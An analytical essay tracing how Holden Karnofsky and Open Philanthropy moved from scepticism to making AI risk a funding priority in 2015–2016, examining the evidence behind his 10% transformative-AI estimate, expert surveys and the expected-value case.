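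In March 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* called the conference "a major update". Karnofsky's staff took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise saw real risks and thought useful preparatory research was possible. Karnofsky was more cautious in 2016. He did not think the letter clearly endorsed Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was so broad. But from everything he knew, including reports from people who attended the conference, he concluded that he had been wrong to guess that strong hidden counterarguments existed.

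In their August 2015 report on AI as a possible cause, Karnofsky and his colleagues considered what the signatures meant for loss of control in particular. If the signatories wanted research on it, that was a reason to take it more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which suggested that people well placed to examine it were failing to do so, and that was also a reason for concern. Because the signatures supported concern on either reading, they were weak evidence for it. The staff would have counted the signatures against the risk if a signatory had publicly explained why loss of control was not worth studying, but they had seen nobody do that.

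### New evidence, or the removal of old evidence?

By early 2015 Karnofsky accepted that the alignment problem was a real risk. He had also concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because alignment combined technical and social questions and did not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem. He now took the silence of AI researchers as a sign that hardly anyone had examined the question.

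Learning that experts never studied the risk doesn't make it more probable than it seemed before their silence was counted against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts by giving the worry a 50% chance of being sound. They assume experts have studied it and would stay silent 10% of the time if it were sound and 90% of the time if it weren't. The experts' silence then lowers the probability to 10%. If the person later learns that the experts never studied it, the probability returns to 50%, because the experts would have been silent either way. That is a fivefold rise, although the person has learned nothing new about AI.

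Most of what Karnofsky observed between 2013 and 2015 removed his main reason for rejecting Bostrom and MIRI's argument without adding support for it. Some of it did add support, since Russell was an expert who agreed. The staff also said they had made "fairly extensive" attempts to find counterarguments, including approaching senior computer scientists. Finding none is a modest reason to believe the argument, provided the search would have found good counterarguments had they existed.

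They were looking for arguments that the risks weren't worth preparing for. A critic could fail to supply one and still be right that the risks would never materialise. They thought a plausible danger, great uncertainty about it and extremely large stakes were enough to favour preparing. So when the evidence against the risk fell away, much of the remaining case for preparing rested on the size of the stakes, as it had in Karnofsky's June 2014 note.

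A sceptic could object that Karnofsky's samples were not representative. People who accept an invitation to a conference on AI's dangers and opportunities, from an institute whose mission is to reduce existential risk, are more likely than their colleagues to take the dangers seriously. A researcher who thinks a book is silly will usually not review it. The samples also overlapped. Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich, the three senior researchers GiveWell had interviewed, all went to Puerto Rico and signed the letter, and so did Steinhardt, who attended on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

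Karnofsky was testing whether AI researchers had a strong counterargument that they weren't bothering to state, not claiming that most of them agreed with Bostrom, which these samples could never have shown. A public dispute over a popular book is a reasonable place to look for such a counterargument. But his 2012 hypothesis was about experts who don't bother to engage, and the researchers who skipped the conference and ignored the book are the most likely to fit that description. His only evidence about them was his friends' reports that the arguments were new to their colleagues. He called his reasons for changing his mind "far from conclusive", and said he would not necessarily consider readers unreasonable if they weren't persuaded.

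The lesson he drew makes the problem a little worse. He resolved to require less proof before concluding that people were ignoring an unusual idea out of inattention, and to give more weight to arguments that had caught the attention of the relevant effective altruists. That should help him find neglected causes sooner, but it also weakens a check on mistakes, because he would now discount outsiders' silence on less evidence.

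### Changes that drove one another

Karnofsky gave several other reasons for changing his mind. The one most directly relevant to the risk was that progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning had made him less confident that people could build advanced AI as a transparent tool. This was new evidence about AI, and it did not depend on anyone's opinion of MIRI.

He had also come to think better of the people making the argument. He had once believed that many of them relied on Pascal's mugging, but conversations with staff at MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) persuaded him that they generally expected to give positive arguments for probabilities of at least 1%, or at least 10%. He was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman, an FHI researcher who read the academic literature about as critically as GiveWell did. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had also investigated many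 causes, and those that most excited effective altruists, such as farm animal welfare and biosecurity, had done well on its tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. MIRI also seemed better run and more focused.

Karnofsky used to think that people with strong conventional achievements had better judgement than those who mainly reasoned well in conversation. He expected to move towards the views of the conventionally successful as he learned more about effective altruists' favourite subjects. He moved the other way, and came to think that successful people were often too busy to consider questions outside their own work.

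Karnofsky had also become more open to speculative projects in general. In 2007 he distrusted any plan that lacked what he called feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see the result and adjust. Then GiveWell's staff studied 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and he was surprised by how many had turned out close to what the funder first intended. He also read history himself and found thinkers who had been right long before they could test their ideas. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for example, had argued from simple principles for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. Karnofsky knew that people who were right tend to be remembered, but doubted that this explained the whole pattern. He had done most of this reading in his spare time and kept few records, so nobody can check how representative his examples were.

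In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described his shifts on AI risk, effective altruism and speculative projects as "driven by a number of factors, including by each other". His new view of AI risk was among the main reasons he thought better of effective altruists, because they seemed to have noticed an important problem early. His better opinion of them then made him more inclined to trust their arguments about AI. Counting both changes as support for prioritizing AI risk therefore partly counts the same evidence twice. The results on farm animals and biosecurity are a separate reason to trust the community, since they did not depend on whether it was right about AI.

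### The 2015 cause report and the first grant

The developments that had convinced Karnofsky the risk was real also made him worry that the field no longer needed Open Philanthropy, since other people might have noticed the same things. After the conference, Elon Musk had pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial. In March 2015 the staff made biosecurity their top priority among global catastrophic risks. They placed AI in the next group, with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms, partly because they didn't know what Musk's money would leave undone.

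The cause report that Karnofsky's staff published in August wrote up the shallow investigation they had begun in January 2014, and its sources were closely connected. It credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with first making two of the main arguments, which drew on the power humans have gained over other species through a seemingly small advantage in intelligence. Steinhardt explained why values might be harder for machines to learn than facts. A system can correct a false belief about the world when its predictions turn out wrong, but it may never get evidence that its values are wrong. Dario Amodei, also a technical advisor, raised the concern that governments might use advanced AI in ways that upset nuclear deterrence. Amodei and Steinhardt reviewed and approved several of the paragraphs that drew on their advice.

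The staff also listed serious doubts. Narrow systems might transform the world before anyone built a general one, and tools might arrive before agents. An AI with a bad goal might tamper with its own reward and harm nobody. Progress from below human ability to above it might be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from strong amateur level to beating every human. And since the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, later researchers might do the important work anyway, making early efforts redundant.

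Work on AI risk was highly neglected. MIRI and FHI each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and people with substantial expertise in machine learning did very little of the existing work.

FLI's research competition let Open Philanthropy test whether Musk's donation had already filled the funding gap. FLI planned to award about $6 million of the donation in the first round, but nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million. Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with Amodei's help and concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it expected to contribute at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the review panel's final meeting in late June, and it settled on $1,186,000, enough for FLI to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. In July, FLI announced about $7 million for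 37 projects.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives several reasons for the decision. This was the first formal competition in the field, and the staff wanted academics to feel that applying had been worthwhile, to avoid putting talented people off the subject. Another reason was that Open Philanthropy's contribution got around a restriction on Musk's money. His donation came in equal installments of $2 million a year for three years, so FLI could not spend the whole budget if it funded any project shorter than that.

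The staff also recorded what had gone wrong. They found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had led them to expect, and noted that FLI was both their partner and an organisation asking them for money. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Deep learning, whose progress had helped change Karnofsky's mind, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. The staff thought the biggest risk was that the research might not be useful.

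The competition brought new people into the field, but it also paid people who had already influenced Open Philanthropy's view of the risk. Russell and Dietterich led winning projects. Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre and MIRI received $300,000, together about a quarter of the round. GiveWell disclosed many personal ties. For example, one applicant was a paid scientific advisor to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff. Daniel Dewey, an FHI researcher who helped FLI run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision.

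Open Philanthropy then hired Dewey as a contractor to survey the whole field. Karnofsky wrote that the competition, the survey and his changing view of how soon transformative AI might arrive made the cause more appealing to him during 2015. Dewey later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk.

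## 2016: the estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the alignment problem was real, but it would hardly have been urgent if advanced AI were centuries away. Over the next year he investigated when transformative AI might arrive, and on 6 May 2016 he published his estimate in the post that defined the term. He warned that he had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about the date.

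Karnofsky nevertheless put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident, though not highly confident, that a maximally thorough investigation would agree, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. Someone who accepted only the 1% figure would still be accepting a one-in-a-hundred chance of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

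A year later, Dewey (2017) gave the estimate a fixed date in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He described it as a greater than 10% chance by 2036, to avoid still saying "20 years" as the years passed.

### What the most-cited researchers expected

Karnofsky started with expert opinion because he thought readers would expect it to be the most useful evidence. Some prominent researchers had said dangerous AI was very far off. Andrew Ng, for example, compared working on the problem to combating overpopulation on Mars, and said evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky thought Ng could be right about some kinds of AI, but he could not find a systematic argument for the view. He also preferred surveys to brief public remarks.

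To choose among the surveys he relied on Luke Muehlhauser, formerly MIRI's executive director, who had reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, found that most surveys had polled people who mostly weren't AI scientists, people already enthusiastic about human-level AI, or people whom nobody had selected by an objective standard. He thought only one sample avoided all three problems. It came from Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, who had written in 2013 to the 100 most-cited living AI researchers. (They surveyed three other groups as well.)

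Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Of the 100, 29 replied.

| Chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
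|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The means are later than the medians because nobody could name a year before 2012, while the form accepted any year up to 5000. On either measure, the 10% point fell within 20 years of Karnofsky's post. He also thought high-level machine intelligence would mostly be harder to reach than transformative AI, so transformative AI should be more likely by any given date. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points gives about a 28% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2036 using the medians and about 12% using the means. This is crude, since the median answers to separate questions are not any one person's forecast, but it suggests "at least 10%" was a cautious reading of the survey.

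Karnofsky still gave the survey little weight, mainly because respondents had probably answered off the cuff, without building a model or breaking the question into parts they could investigate. He also thought that people who answer such a survey may be unusually enthusiastic about AI and so give dates that are too early. But some may have extrapolated from the past without allowing for the new money and researchers in the field, and so given dates that are too late. Since 2010, DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory and OpenAI had all started work, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. (Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had itself invested in Vicarious, another laboratory on his list.) And if a few approaches turned out to be enough, a survey average would give the people working on them no more weight than anyone else.

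Müller and Bostrom claimed less for their results than many people who cited them. They wrote that they aimed to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make well-founded predictions. They pressed 17 of the top researchers who had not replied, and the two who then answered gave earlier dates than the mean and median. Two answers are too few to show that the other 69 who did not reply would have agreed. They also left answers of "never" out of the averages. Across all four groups, only 2 of 170 respondents ticked "never" for a 10% chance, so counting them would hardly change the figure Karnofsky relied on. But 28 ticked it for a 90% chance, which weakens his further claim that the survey implied a 90% chance well within 200 years, especially if that claim is based on the mean, which cannot include "never" answers.

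A later survey of AI researchers, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), criticised the sample because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and the largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky had avoided this problem by using only the 29 experts' answers.

In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni tried to correct the impression that the survey had left by asking 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Etzioni published the results that September, four months after Karnofsky's post, in MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think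 Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

Etzioni's results conflict with Karnofsky's estimate less than the headline suggests. Respondents had to choose one period, so someone who saw a 10% chance within 20 years and an even chance by 2050 would have chosen "more than 25 years". Stuart Russell, who was worried about AI, chose it too. Russell and Allan Dafoe published a reply that found the two surveys' results similar, according to FHI, where Dafoe was a research associate. The quarter of respondents who answered "never" are harder to reconcile with Müller and Bostrom's figures, though superintelligence is a more demanding target than transformative AI.

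### Computing power and the brain

Karnofsky next looked for trends he could project forward. The best-known method estimates how many calculations a human brain performs each second, then projects the falling price of computing forward to find when that much will be affordable. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, had collected several versions, and Muehlhauser summarised them. One, based on the roboticist Hans Moravec's approach, implied that people could already rent computing power equivalent to a brain's for about $3 an hour. Another gave dates between 2027 and 2055 for a machine that could compete with a person earning $100 an hour, and a third put the key date between 2042 and 2087.

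Muehlhauser placed very little weight on any of them. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and better algorithms can make up for slower machines. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He noted that engineers had probably had the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but could not build a tiny robot that finds its own energy and works with others to build a home in the wild.

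Karnofsky concluded that computers might already match the brain's processing power and, if not, had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. He too thought this had very limited relevance to what AI could do. He wrote that surveys and trends together gave "relatively little to go on". Muehlhauser also warned that surveys and trends were "not fully independent", because experts may have based their guesses on the popular hardware projections by Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

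### Recent results in vision, speech and games

Karnofsky put much more weight on a separate case, which he built by discussing recent progress in AI with his technical advisors. Dewey listed the results that the advisors thought had most impressed or surprised academic researchers. They left out self-driving cars and IBM's Watson, which impressed the public more.

In the ImageNet contest, programs label photographs and are usually judged by their error rate, which is how often the right label is missing from their five best guesses. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% error rate of a trained person. In 2012, the year deep learning broke through, it fell by 9.4 percentage points, about three times the usual annual drop.

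The error rate on Switchboard, a standard speech recognition test, fell from about 24% to about 16% in 2011 with the switch to deep networks, and reached about 8% by 2015. Late in 2015, the Deep Speech 2 system beat trained human transcribers by 1.5% to 3% on three of four tests. The Go program AlphaGo won 8 of 10 games against a professional in October 2015, and 4 of 5 against the leading player Lee Sedol the following March.

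Karnofsky added several qualifications. Image classifiers did badly on pictures very unlike those in ImageNet. DeepMind had trained a separate copy of its Atari player for each game. AlphaGo's success was perhaps not surprising, given the money and hardware behind it. Researchers had also applied deep learning to describing images, translating phrases and answering questions, but it seldom performed at a human level.

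These results mattered to Karnofsky because they were evidence about how many discoveries transformative AI would need. Many people he spoke to assumed that each human ability, such as reading scientific papers or designing experiments, required its own kind of algorithm. If so, progress would come from very many specialised insights. Others thought that the brain reuses a few algorithms for almost everything, so a few general methods might produce rapid progress everywhere. Karnofsky thought most past progress in AI fitted the specialised view, but that deep learning, a single method that worked on images, sound and games, was some evidence for the general one. He saw a "live possibility" that deep learning and perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough for transformative AI.

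It was reasonable to take this possibility seriously, but the list was poor evidence of how likely it was. The advisors had picked successes for being impressive, and nobody had made a matching list of problems on which deep learning had made little progress. The advisors were also not detached judges, since Amodei was the first named author of the Deep Speech 2 paper.

### The list of core open problems

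In the months before the post, the advisors had been writing a document on "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced. Open Philanthropy held a meeting at its offices for Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and three other early-career researchers from leading institutions, and the six continued revising the document together. They also discussed research that might solve each problem. Karnofsky hoped they would publish the document, but he left the choice to them and did not describe its contents in detail.

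The list did not seem especially long to him, though he thought it highly possible that the six had missed many problems. Several of the problems might share a solution, and further development of deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error, or more study of the brain. By contrast, he could name several steps in growing meat from stem cells that would clearly take a long time because of slow experiments and regulation. Some problems in AI could still prove very hard, and he said that one of them, unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, could slow progress dramatically. The pooled opinions of the people working on the document pointed to a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

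The advisors' figure is the only probability for transformative AI itself that the post attributes to anyone other than Karnofsky. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave dates for a different milestone. The advisors' figure matches the published one, which fits Karnofsky's statement that he gave his advisors' views more weight than surveys or trends.

Karnofsky had reasons to trust Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt. He noted in footnotes that Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, and that Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, had published nine papers at prominent computer science conferences. He also found that his ideas about which human abilities would be hard to reproduce were far behind theirs. For example, he had thought of creativity as mysterious, but came to understand that a system with a good model of a problem and a way to judge solutions has little trouble producing ideas that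 people call creative.

But the process also affected who took part. Karnofsky wanted people who knew the latest research, could estimate probabilities, and would spend a lot of time on speculative work that was unlikely to help their careers. Researchers who thought transformative AI was far off would have had little reason to volunteer. He had raised this worry about people who filled in a short questionnaire, and it applies more strongly to six people who worked on the subject for months. He admitted that the three advisors were not a representative sample, but he had also discussed his conclusions with a significant number of other AI researchers. These conversations were confidential and often short, and he said only that he "saw few signs" that his view was clearly unreasonable.

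### What an outsider could check

Karnofsky told readers that they should not expect the post to convince them, and said which parts of his evidence they could verify. They could search for surveys and trends themselves, and he said he would be quite surprised if they found important data he had missed. They could confirm with technical help that deep learning had made major advances. Experts would probably agree that nobody knew whether AI needed many insights or a few.

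Karnofsky conceded that checking all of this would not be enough to justify the estimate, because readers would also have to accept the advisors' judgement of the core problems. Publishing the list would not have solved this, because an outsider could not tell whether the six had chosen the right problems or judged them well. Karnofsky had come to trust the advisors after knowing them for a long time, and he could only suggest that readers develop similar relationships or become technical experts.

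### The objection from past false alarms

AI researchers had promised too much before, so some people told Karnofsky to heavily discount their current claims. He looked to Muehlhauser's research for an answer. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser read histories of the field and traced many famous predictions to their sources.

He found that optimism had peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for a machine cleverer than any person to around 1994. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. But popular accounts exaggerate this optimism. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the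 general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and he denied having said it. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level computing within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high.

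Karnofsky concluded that researchers had been too optimistic in at least one period, and admitted that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them at the time. But he saw little sign of the same mistake since, and thought the history justified discounting forecasts only slightly more than one usually would for enthusiasm. He also answered the objection that such an extreme prediction needs very strong evidence, pointing out that farming and industry had both transformed civilisation within the last 10,000 years.

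Karnofsky was right that one bad period cannot establish how often such forecasts fail. But his forecast resembles those of the 1960s more than he allowed. The optimists of that decade included leading researchers who saw new methods succeed on early problems and underestimated what remained, and six early-career researchers might make the same error with a list of core problems. Karnofsky's better defence is that most of the early optimists expected success, whereas he claimed only that it had at least a 10% chance.

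The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI in 1965, and Muehlhauser judged his arguments largely correct and impressive in hindsight, though AI researchers had hardly responded to them. When Müller and Bostrom later surveyed him as a conference participant, Dreyfus refused to fill in the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. He was not among the top 100, so his refusal did not affect the figures Karnofsky used, but it shows that a survey can miss well-informed sceptics because they decline to answer.

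The wider record of forecasts was too limited to support firm conclusions. Of 65 individual forecasts that researchers had collected, Muehlhauser traced 18 to a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s and 23 to one series of interviews. Contractors working with MIRI had assembled the original collection, and he suspected that people with other contacts would have found different forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) later looked at long-range forecasting in general and found it difficult to learn much from past exercises, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to judge as right or wrong.

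### Why Karnofsky thought this was not Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky thought the objection he had made in 2012 did not apply to his estimate, because he had done an investigation that could have led him to a different conclusion. A longer list of core problems or lower odds from the advisors would have changed his view most. He would also have thought quite differently if the surveyed experts had put their 10% date much later, or if trends had clearly shown that computers were still several decades from matching the brain.

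He also argued that 10% was large enough for him to tell apart from smaller probabilities. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less, and gave the same estimate for a broad-spectrum cancer drug as effective as Gleevec, a very successful leukaemia drug. Without the investigation, he said, these might have looked about as likely as transformative AI. He thought his estimate was very unlikely to fall below 10% without at least another 6 to 12 months of work.

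These are good reasons to think he was not being mugged, since he had spent a year investigating the probability. The 1% floor also helped, because it meant the case did not depend on a probability too small to reason about. The point about another 6 to 12 months is weaker. An estimate can be stable because the evidence for it is strong or because more evidence is hard to find, and he had written that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood at all.

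### When consistency is weak support

Karnofsky said in summary that all the information he had collected was "consistent with" a real possibility that only a few major breakthroughs separated AI from human-level performance on many tasks. He added that none of the evidence supported a figure below 10%. This consistency may provide very little support, because evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely to turn up when the hypothesis is true than when it is false.

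Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts by giving transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, then finds three independent pieces of evidence consistent with that hypothesis. If each piece is twice as likely to turn up when transformative AI is near as when it is far away, the chance rises to about 30%. If each is only 1.1 times as likely, the chance rises to about 6.5%.

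The surveys are relatively weak evidence. In the 1972 poll, more than a quarter of the specialists expected human-level computing within 20 years, and it did not arrive, so specialists evidently make short forecasts even when AI is far off. The brain comparison was also weak evidence, because estimates of the brain's computing power differed by so many orders of magnitude that the comparison was unlikely to show clearly that computers were decades short. The recent deep learning results were better evidence for general methods, though researchers could have had the same success with images and speech and still been stuck on reasoning for decades.

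The list of core open problems was the most informative test, because a short list is more likely if few obstacles remain. But researchers cannot list obstacles nobody has run into yet, so they might have drawn up a short list even if many remained.

Using 10% as the starting figure needed positive support, which came mainly from the advisors' odds. The lack of a good argument for going below 10% was not enough. By the same reasoning, someone who had started at 3% could have stayed there, since the evidence gave no solid justification for going higher either. The advisors' forecast may have been excellent, but the surveys and trends could do little to confirm it.

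In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that conceding only a 10% chance by 2036 had done harm, because it sounded calm when people should have been alarmed. A commenter, evidently Karnofsky, replied that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had felt like "plenty to motivate urgent action", and that he now puts the chance above 50%. Another commenter called the 2016 post's discussion of recent progress and core problems "pretty prescient". The spread of language models, which apply one general method to a very wide range of tasks, supports Karnofsky's hypothesis that a few methods might achieve a great deal. It is less evidence for or against the 10% estimate, which would be compatible with transformative AI arriving or not arriving by 2036.

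## 2016: the decision to make AI risk a top priority

In a second post that May, Karnofsky argued for acting on a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He applied Open Philanthropy's three tests for a cause, rating AI risk extremely high on importance, high on neglectedness and reasonable on tractability.

### The case under the three tests

Karnofsky expected AI to do a great deal of good, so the importance of the cause came from what could go wrong. If AI sped up the invention of an enormously powerful technology, he thought the damage from misuse could be "nearly limitless" and possibly permanent. He was less sure about accidents, including the alignment failures he had spent years weighing. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but that the stakes might still make the risk very important. He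 had heard very different opinions on this and thought he might change his mind within a year. He ranked unemployment and inequality lower because he expected them to develop gradually and to get more attention from others.

Companies and universities were working heavily on AI but very little on its risks. Most of the few organisations that specialised in the risks had ties to effective altruism. Elon Musk, the main funder of FLI's research competition, was concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. In 2012 he had counted experts' lack of interest against the cause, but he now saw it as a reason to fund the work.

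He wrote that he had long seen the cause as important and neglected, and that his biggest reservation had been tractability. Transformative AI could quite plausibly be more than 100 years away, and by then the methods might have changed so much that technical work done in 2016 would be irrelevant. He gave two reasons for putting less weight on this argument. The first was the 10% estimate, because the argument is much weaker if transformative AI arrives within 20 years. The second was that conversations about open technical problems had persuaded him there was plenty worth doing whatever the date. For example, researchers could study how a system might learn what people value, or detect that its surroundings had changed from those it trained in. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper whose authors included Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt.

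Karnofsky thought that even if the early research proved useless, it could train people who would be useful later. Open Philanthropy already took this patient approach to immigration and macroeconomic policy. Tractability was the weakest of the three criteria for AI risk, and he still had real questions about whether there was work worth doing. He concluded that a reasonable amount of potential was enough, given the cause's importance and neglectedness.

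### The expected-value step

The case for AI's importance depended on Karnofsky's claim that its stakes were so much higher than those of American policy causes that they more than made up for AI having only a 10% chance of becoming relevant within 20 years. He gave no figure for the stakes.

Suppose the best policy cause has 1 unit of good at stake and is certain to matter within 20 years, while transformative AI has 100 units at stake if it arrives. With a 10% chance of arrival, the expected stakes for AI are 10 units, which still makes it ten times as important as the policy cause. The table shows the results for other stakes and a lower probability.

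| Units at stake with AI (policy cause = 1) | Expected value at a 10% chance | Expected value at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

At a 10% chance, AI ranks above the policy cause if its stakes are more than 10 times as large. At a 1% chance, the only figure in which Karnofsky had high confidence, its stakes must be more than 100 times as large. Someone who thinks they are 10,000 times as large would therefore still favor AI at 1%, but someone who thinks they are 100 times as large would rate the two causes equally.

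Capping the stakes, as cluster thinking does, has a similar effect. A cluster thinker who counted AI as at most five times as important as the policy cause would rank AI lower even at a 10% probability. With a cap of 100 times, AI would rank higher at 10%. At 1% the two would tie, and the choice would depend on neglectedness and tractability.

Karnofsky's discount accounts only for the chance that transformative AI does not arrive in time to matter. It could also arrive and go well without help from philanthropists. If its arrival would lead to catastrophe in only one case in ten, the value in the 10% column falls to the value in the 1% column. Karnofsky did not quantify this second discount, but his rough impression that catastrophic accidents were not very likely suggests that it could be large.

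The table also gives no value to preparing for AI that arrives after 20 years. Karnofsky did value it, and would have kept AI as a lower-priority focus area even without the 10% estimate. The chance of AI arriving within 20 years made the cause urgent, because he thought philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when it helps a new field grow.

### Staff time before money

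At first, making AI risk a priority mainly meant giving it senior staff time, which was scarcer at Open Philanthropy than money. There were few AI grants that it could make quickly, and Karnofsky normally preferred causes with more of them. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky assigned Dewey to AI full-time and said that he and Beckstead would also spend significant time on it. Because he and Beckstead both worked across many causes, he expected "major opportunity costs", including less capacity for choosing new causes and comparing cost-effectiveness. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants in each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. He set no such target for AI, where he said the main goal was to prepare for later grants.

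In its review a year later, Open Philanthropy reported about $11 million in AI grants, out of more than $100 million in total. Biosecurity received a little over $21 million, criminal justice reform about $20 million and farm animal welfare about $15 million. About half of the AI money, $5.56 million, went to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell led. The staff could not yet point to any tangible impact, but they still considered the cause highly promising and planned to keep spending time on it.

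They also reported that the AI work had not forced them to cut or suspend any other top-priority work. It did have some effect on other plans, since Karnofsky had given its demands on senior staff as one reason for setting no goal for scientific research in 2016. But the bet took fairly little away from other work, and a funder can reasonably make such a bet on weaker evidence than it would need before committing most of its money.

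### Twenty-five conversations and the echo chamber

Over about two months, Karnofsky and his colleagues also asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not already know well, and they made a particular effort to find sceptics. They had held 25 of these conversations by the time of the May post. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students or junior researchers.

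The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. They spoke to a couple of highly sceptical researchers, and a few prominent people they suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk. Most of the 25 had not spent much time on the subject, but those who had views mostly seemed to support the plans. The conversations made the staff slightly more positive about the cause.

Ten of the 35 conversations had not taken place, so the share of strong sceptics is uncertain. If "a couple" means two, the share was between about 6% (if none of the other ten people was a strong sceptic) and about a third (if all ten were). This range doesn't describe the whole field, because the staff chose whom to approach and usually had a mutual contact within a couple of steps. The researchers also knew they were talking to a possible funder of work in their field, which gave them a reason to be polite.

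The sample shows that a fair number of established researchers could hear the argument without dismissing it, which Karnofsky would not have predicted in 2012. It is also some evidence that the problem is tractable, because a funder needs AI researchers who are willing to work on it. But researchers who have hardly considered loss of control can't do much to confirm that it is a serious danger.

Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations, since his closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing the staff's belief in the cause too strongly. He did not consider this a decisive objection, for the reasons he had given for relying on trusted advisors, but he said it remained a concern. The 25 conversations reduced the concern a little but could not remove it, because the advisors had supplied the 10% estimate and the researchers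 were commenting on plans the staff had already drawn up.

He also worried about doing harm. Exaggerated media coverage might make researchers hostile to the subject or lead governments to regulate too early, which he thought would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive. Anyone he paid to study misuse would have a reason to seek as much attention for it as possible. Well-funded laboratories might do all the useful work without him, or catastrophic accidents might prove relatively easy to prevent. He still thought a philanthropist in his position should be willing to take major risks, and that this one was worth taking.

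### From one year's priority to a long-term budget

The May decision covered a single year and left open how to divide the billions of dollars Open Philanthropy expected to eventually give away. Karnofsky (2016) took up that question in December in *Worldview Diversification*. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, such as the belief that chickens matter morally or that most of a donor's impact comes through the distant future. He wanted to put significant resources behind each worldview he found highly plausible.

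His main reason was diminishing returns. In causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, he guessed that beyond a certain point ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the others. Splitting the budget equally does 14 units, while spending all of it on the best worldview does only 10.

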